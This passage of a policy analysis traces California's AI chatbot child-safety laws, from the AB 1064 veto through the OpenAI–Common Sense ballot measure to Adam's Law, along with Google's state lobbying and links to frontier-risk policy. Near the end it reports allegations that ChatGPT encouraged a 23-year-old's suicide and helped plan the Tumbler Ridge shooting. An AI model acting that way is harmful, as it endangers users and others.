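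Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, hours after signing SB 243. He wrote that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and promised to work on another bill the next year. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on the companies' lobbying in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*.

Newsom's decisions suggest that he cared more about the burden on AI companies than about which kind of harm a bill addressed. In 2025 he rejected a strict child-safety bill and signed a milder one on the same subject, so his 2024 veto of SB 1047 looks less like a preference for child safety over catastrophic risk.

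### From the veto to the ballot and back

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's text, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Ballot measures can become law in California without the governor's signature. OpenAI then proposed its own measure. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using certain AI systems. Under the terms of each measure, the one with more votes would take effect if both passed.

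On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* calls the alliance surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the measure kept independent audits but dropped families' right to sue. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text, said the measure would also stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children or manipulating them through emotional dependence.

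The compromise annoyed other children's advocates, some of whom had taken no part in the negotiations. They would have needed 546,651 valid signatures to put a rival measure to voters, the same number the joint measure required. Critics quoted by LAist were more worried that if the joint measure passed, the legislature could change it only by a two-thirds vote, which could have made a rule written for the chatbots of 2026 very hard to update. The industry disliked the process too. In an April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) said that the legislature should make decisions about chatbots.

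Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped the measure, so it was not on the November ballot. By late March Common Sense Media was backing the legislation that became Adam's Law, which built on the measure's framework. The legislation kept the measure's audits and restored families' right to sue.

| Version | Independent audits | Companion chatbots for children |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, June 2025 | Required | Prohibited |
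| AB 1064 as vetoed, October 2025 | None | Prohibited if foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Joint ballot measure, January 2026 | Required | Allowed, but without simulated romance or emotional manipulation |
| Adam's Law, September 2026 | Required, by 2029 for the largest operators | Allowed, with reasonable measures against listed harms |

TechNet opposed the audits until the end. It reminded legislators that they had removed the same requirement from SB 243 after hearing from the industry, and argued that audits would expose confidential information without necessarily making children safer. In the joint measure, OpenAI had already accepted audits, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up can.

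Families' right to sue remained in dispute until the last days of the session. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that Altman tried to speak to the governor the week before the vote, and that legislators narrowed the right to sue that Friday. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was involved in the amendment. The bill passed the following Monday, 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says families can still sue over failures in crisis referrals, parental notices, default settings and protections against harmful output.

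In a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, OpenAI praised it for recognising that "AI is not social media". The company stood to benefit from that distinction, as Newsom was about to sign far harsher rules for social media. But the distinction has some merit, since a chatbot that helps with algebra is more useful to a 15-year-old than an endless feed of videos.

### Google and the lighter chatbot bills

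Google worked on bills in several states. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but they were easier on companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could include some of Google's and Meta's. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. They applied the rules for children only in narrow circumstances, such as when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

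Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The bills' similar wording suggests that somebody coordinated them, but it does not prove that Google wrote them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". By September McQue had reported that Google was helping to write chatbot laws while trying to exempt some of its key products.

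The bills in Georgia and Nebraska became law. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was following the bill in Hawaii, feared that laws like these would be "cementing the status quo", because legislators would think they had solved the problem. A weak law can still help if it requires crisis referrals in a state that previously had no rule, but it does harm if it replaces a stricter bill that could have passed. That is more plausible in Nebraska, where legislators had stricter proposals before them.

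Google's national proposals do not fit the selective-blocking hypothesis well. The company's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* asks for modest federal rules on minors, such as disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a ban on gamified rewards, but it also proposes a dedicated regulator for frontier AI. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* argues that the plan treats frontier risk as exceptional and leaves more familiar harms largely to existing law. That would be the opposite of selective blocking, although a company risks little by proposing a regulator that Congress may never create.

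OpenAI sought limits on lawsuits over both child safety and catastrophic risk. Its joint ballot measure gave families no right to sue, and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* describes the company's testimony for a bill that would restrict developers' liability for catastrophes. Companies seem to have objected most consistently to paying damages, whatever the type of harm.

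### Would child safety help frontier policy?

In late 2025, Danny Weiss, Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, said in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* that concern for children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", when the main subject had been the race with China. He compared AI products to car seats, which manufacturers must test before parents can use them. He thought the audits in the original AB 1064, if applied broadly, could also help prevent dangers such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of control.

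Events support Weiss's argument about audits more than his argument about the change of subject. The day before he signed Adam's Law, Newsom signed laws, supported by Anthropic, requiring the state to make rules for independent organisations that evaluate AI models' safety risks and to keep a register of auditors. The assembly committee had suggested aligning the chatbot bill's audits with two such bills, so the same auditing system may eventually serve both purposes. But Newsom had signed SB 53 before Weiss made his argument, and the attack on Hugging Face did more than chatbot deaths to revive frontier legislation in Congress.

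Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, was glad that policymakers took child safety seriously but worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would have preferred federal rules on transparency and audits for frontier companies' safety practices in general, including how they handle risks to children.

Two cases in the committee's analysis support his view. In July 2025 a 23-year-old Texan died by suicide after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. He was too old for the child protections in Adam's Law, though SB 243's suicide protocol now covers adults. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Court filings allege that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months earlier without telling the police. Child-safety laws do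 not cover an adult planning a shooting, and the attack also falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because a person carried it out without a weapon of mass destruction.

Broader rules could close some of these gaps. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the privacy group EPIC, would protect users of all ages. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology at the London School of Economics, prefers rules on how companies design products, because legislators can't list every harm in advance. She told Transformer that adults are just as vulnerable to manipulation. A child-safety law could still be a reasonable first step if legislators later extend it to adults.

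Leicht was more worried that narrow fixes would use up the momentum for broader rules. He suspected that OpenAI was already lobbying for laws modelled on its own commitments. OpenAI's first ballot measure, which mostly restated existing law, supports that suspicion. He also warned against tailoring rules too closely to today's chatbots. Adam's Law limits a child's sessions to an hour each, which may have little effect if AI becomes an assistant that runs in the background all day.

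Leicht's prediction about lost momentum has been less accurate. SB 243 was a narrow law, but California replaced much of it with a far stricter one within 11 months. Frontier legislation also advanced in New York, Illinois and Connecticut after SB 243. California's laws on independent evaluators even resemble the licensed private enforcement he prefers. Frontier laws might have been stronger if campaigners had used the alarm about children to demand them, but nobody can test this.

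Others, including Leicht, feared that popular causes would push extinction off the agenda, which Transformer describes as a longstanding worry in the AI safety community. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and cares mainly about extinction, replied that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that Congress would legislate anyway, and that people who stayed out of coalitions would have no influence over the result.

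The fear came true in Tennessee, but Illinois shows that campaigners could avoid this by promoting a separate frontier bill. There is also some evidence for McCoy's view, since family and children's groups signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate. But they signed it two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and may have been responding to that more than to years of work with frontier-risk groups.
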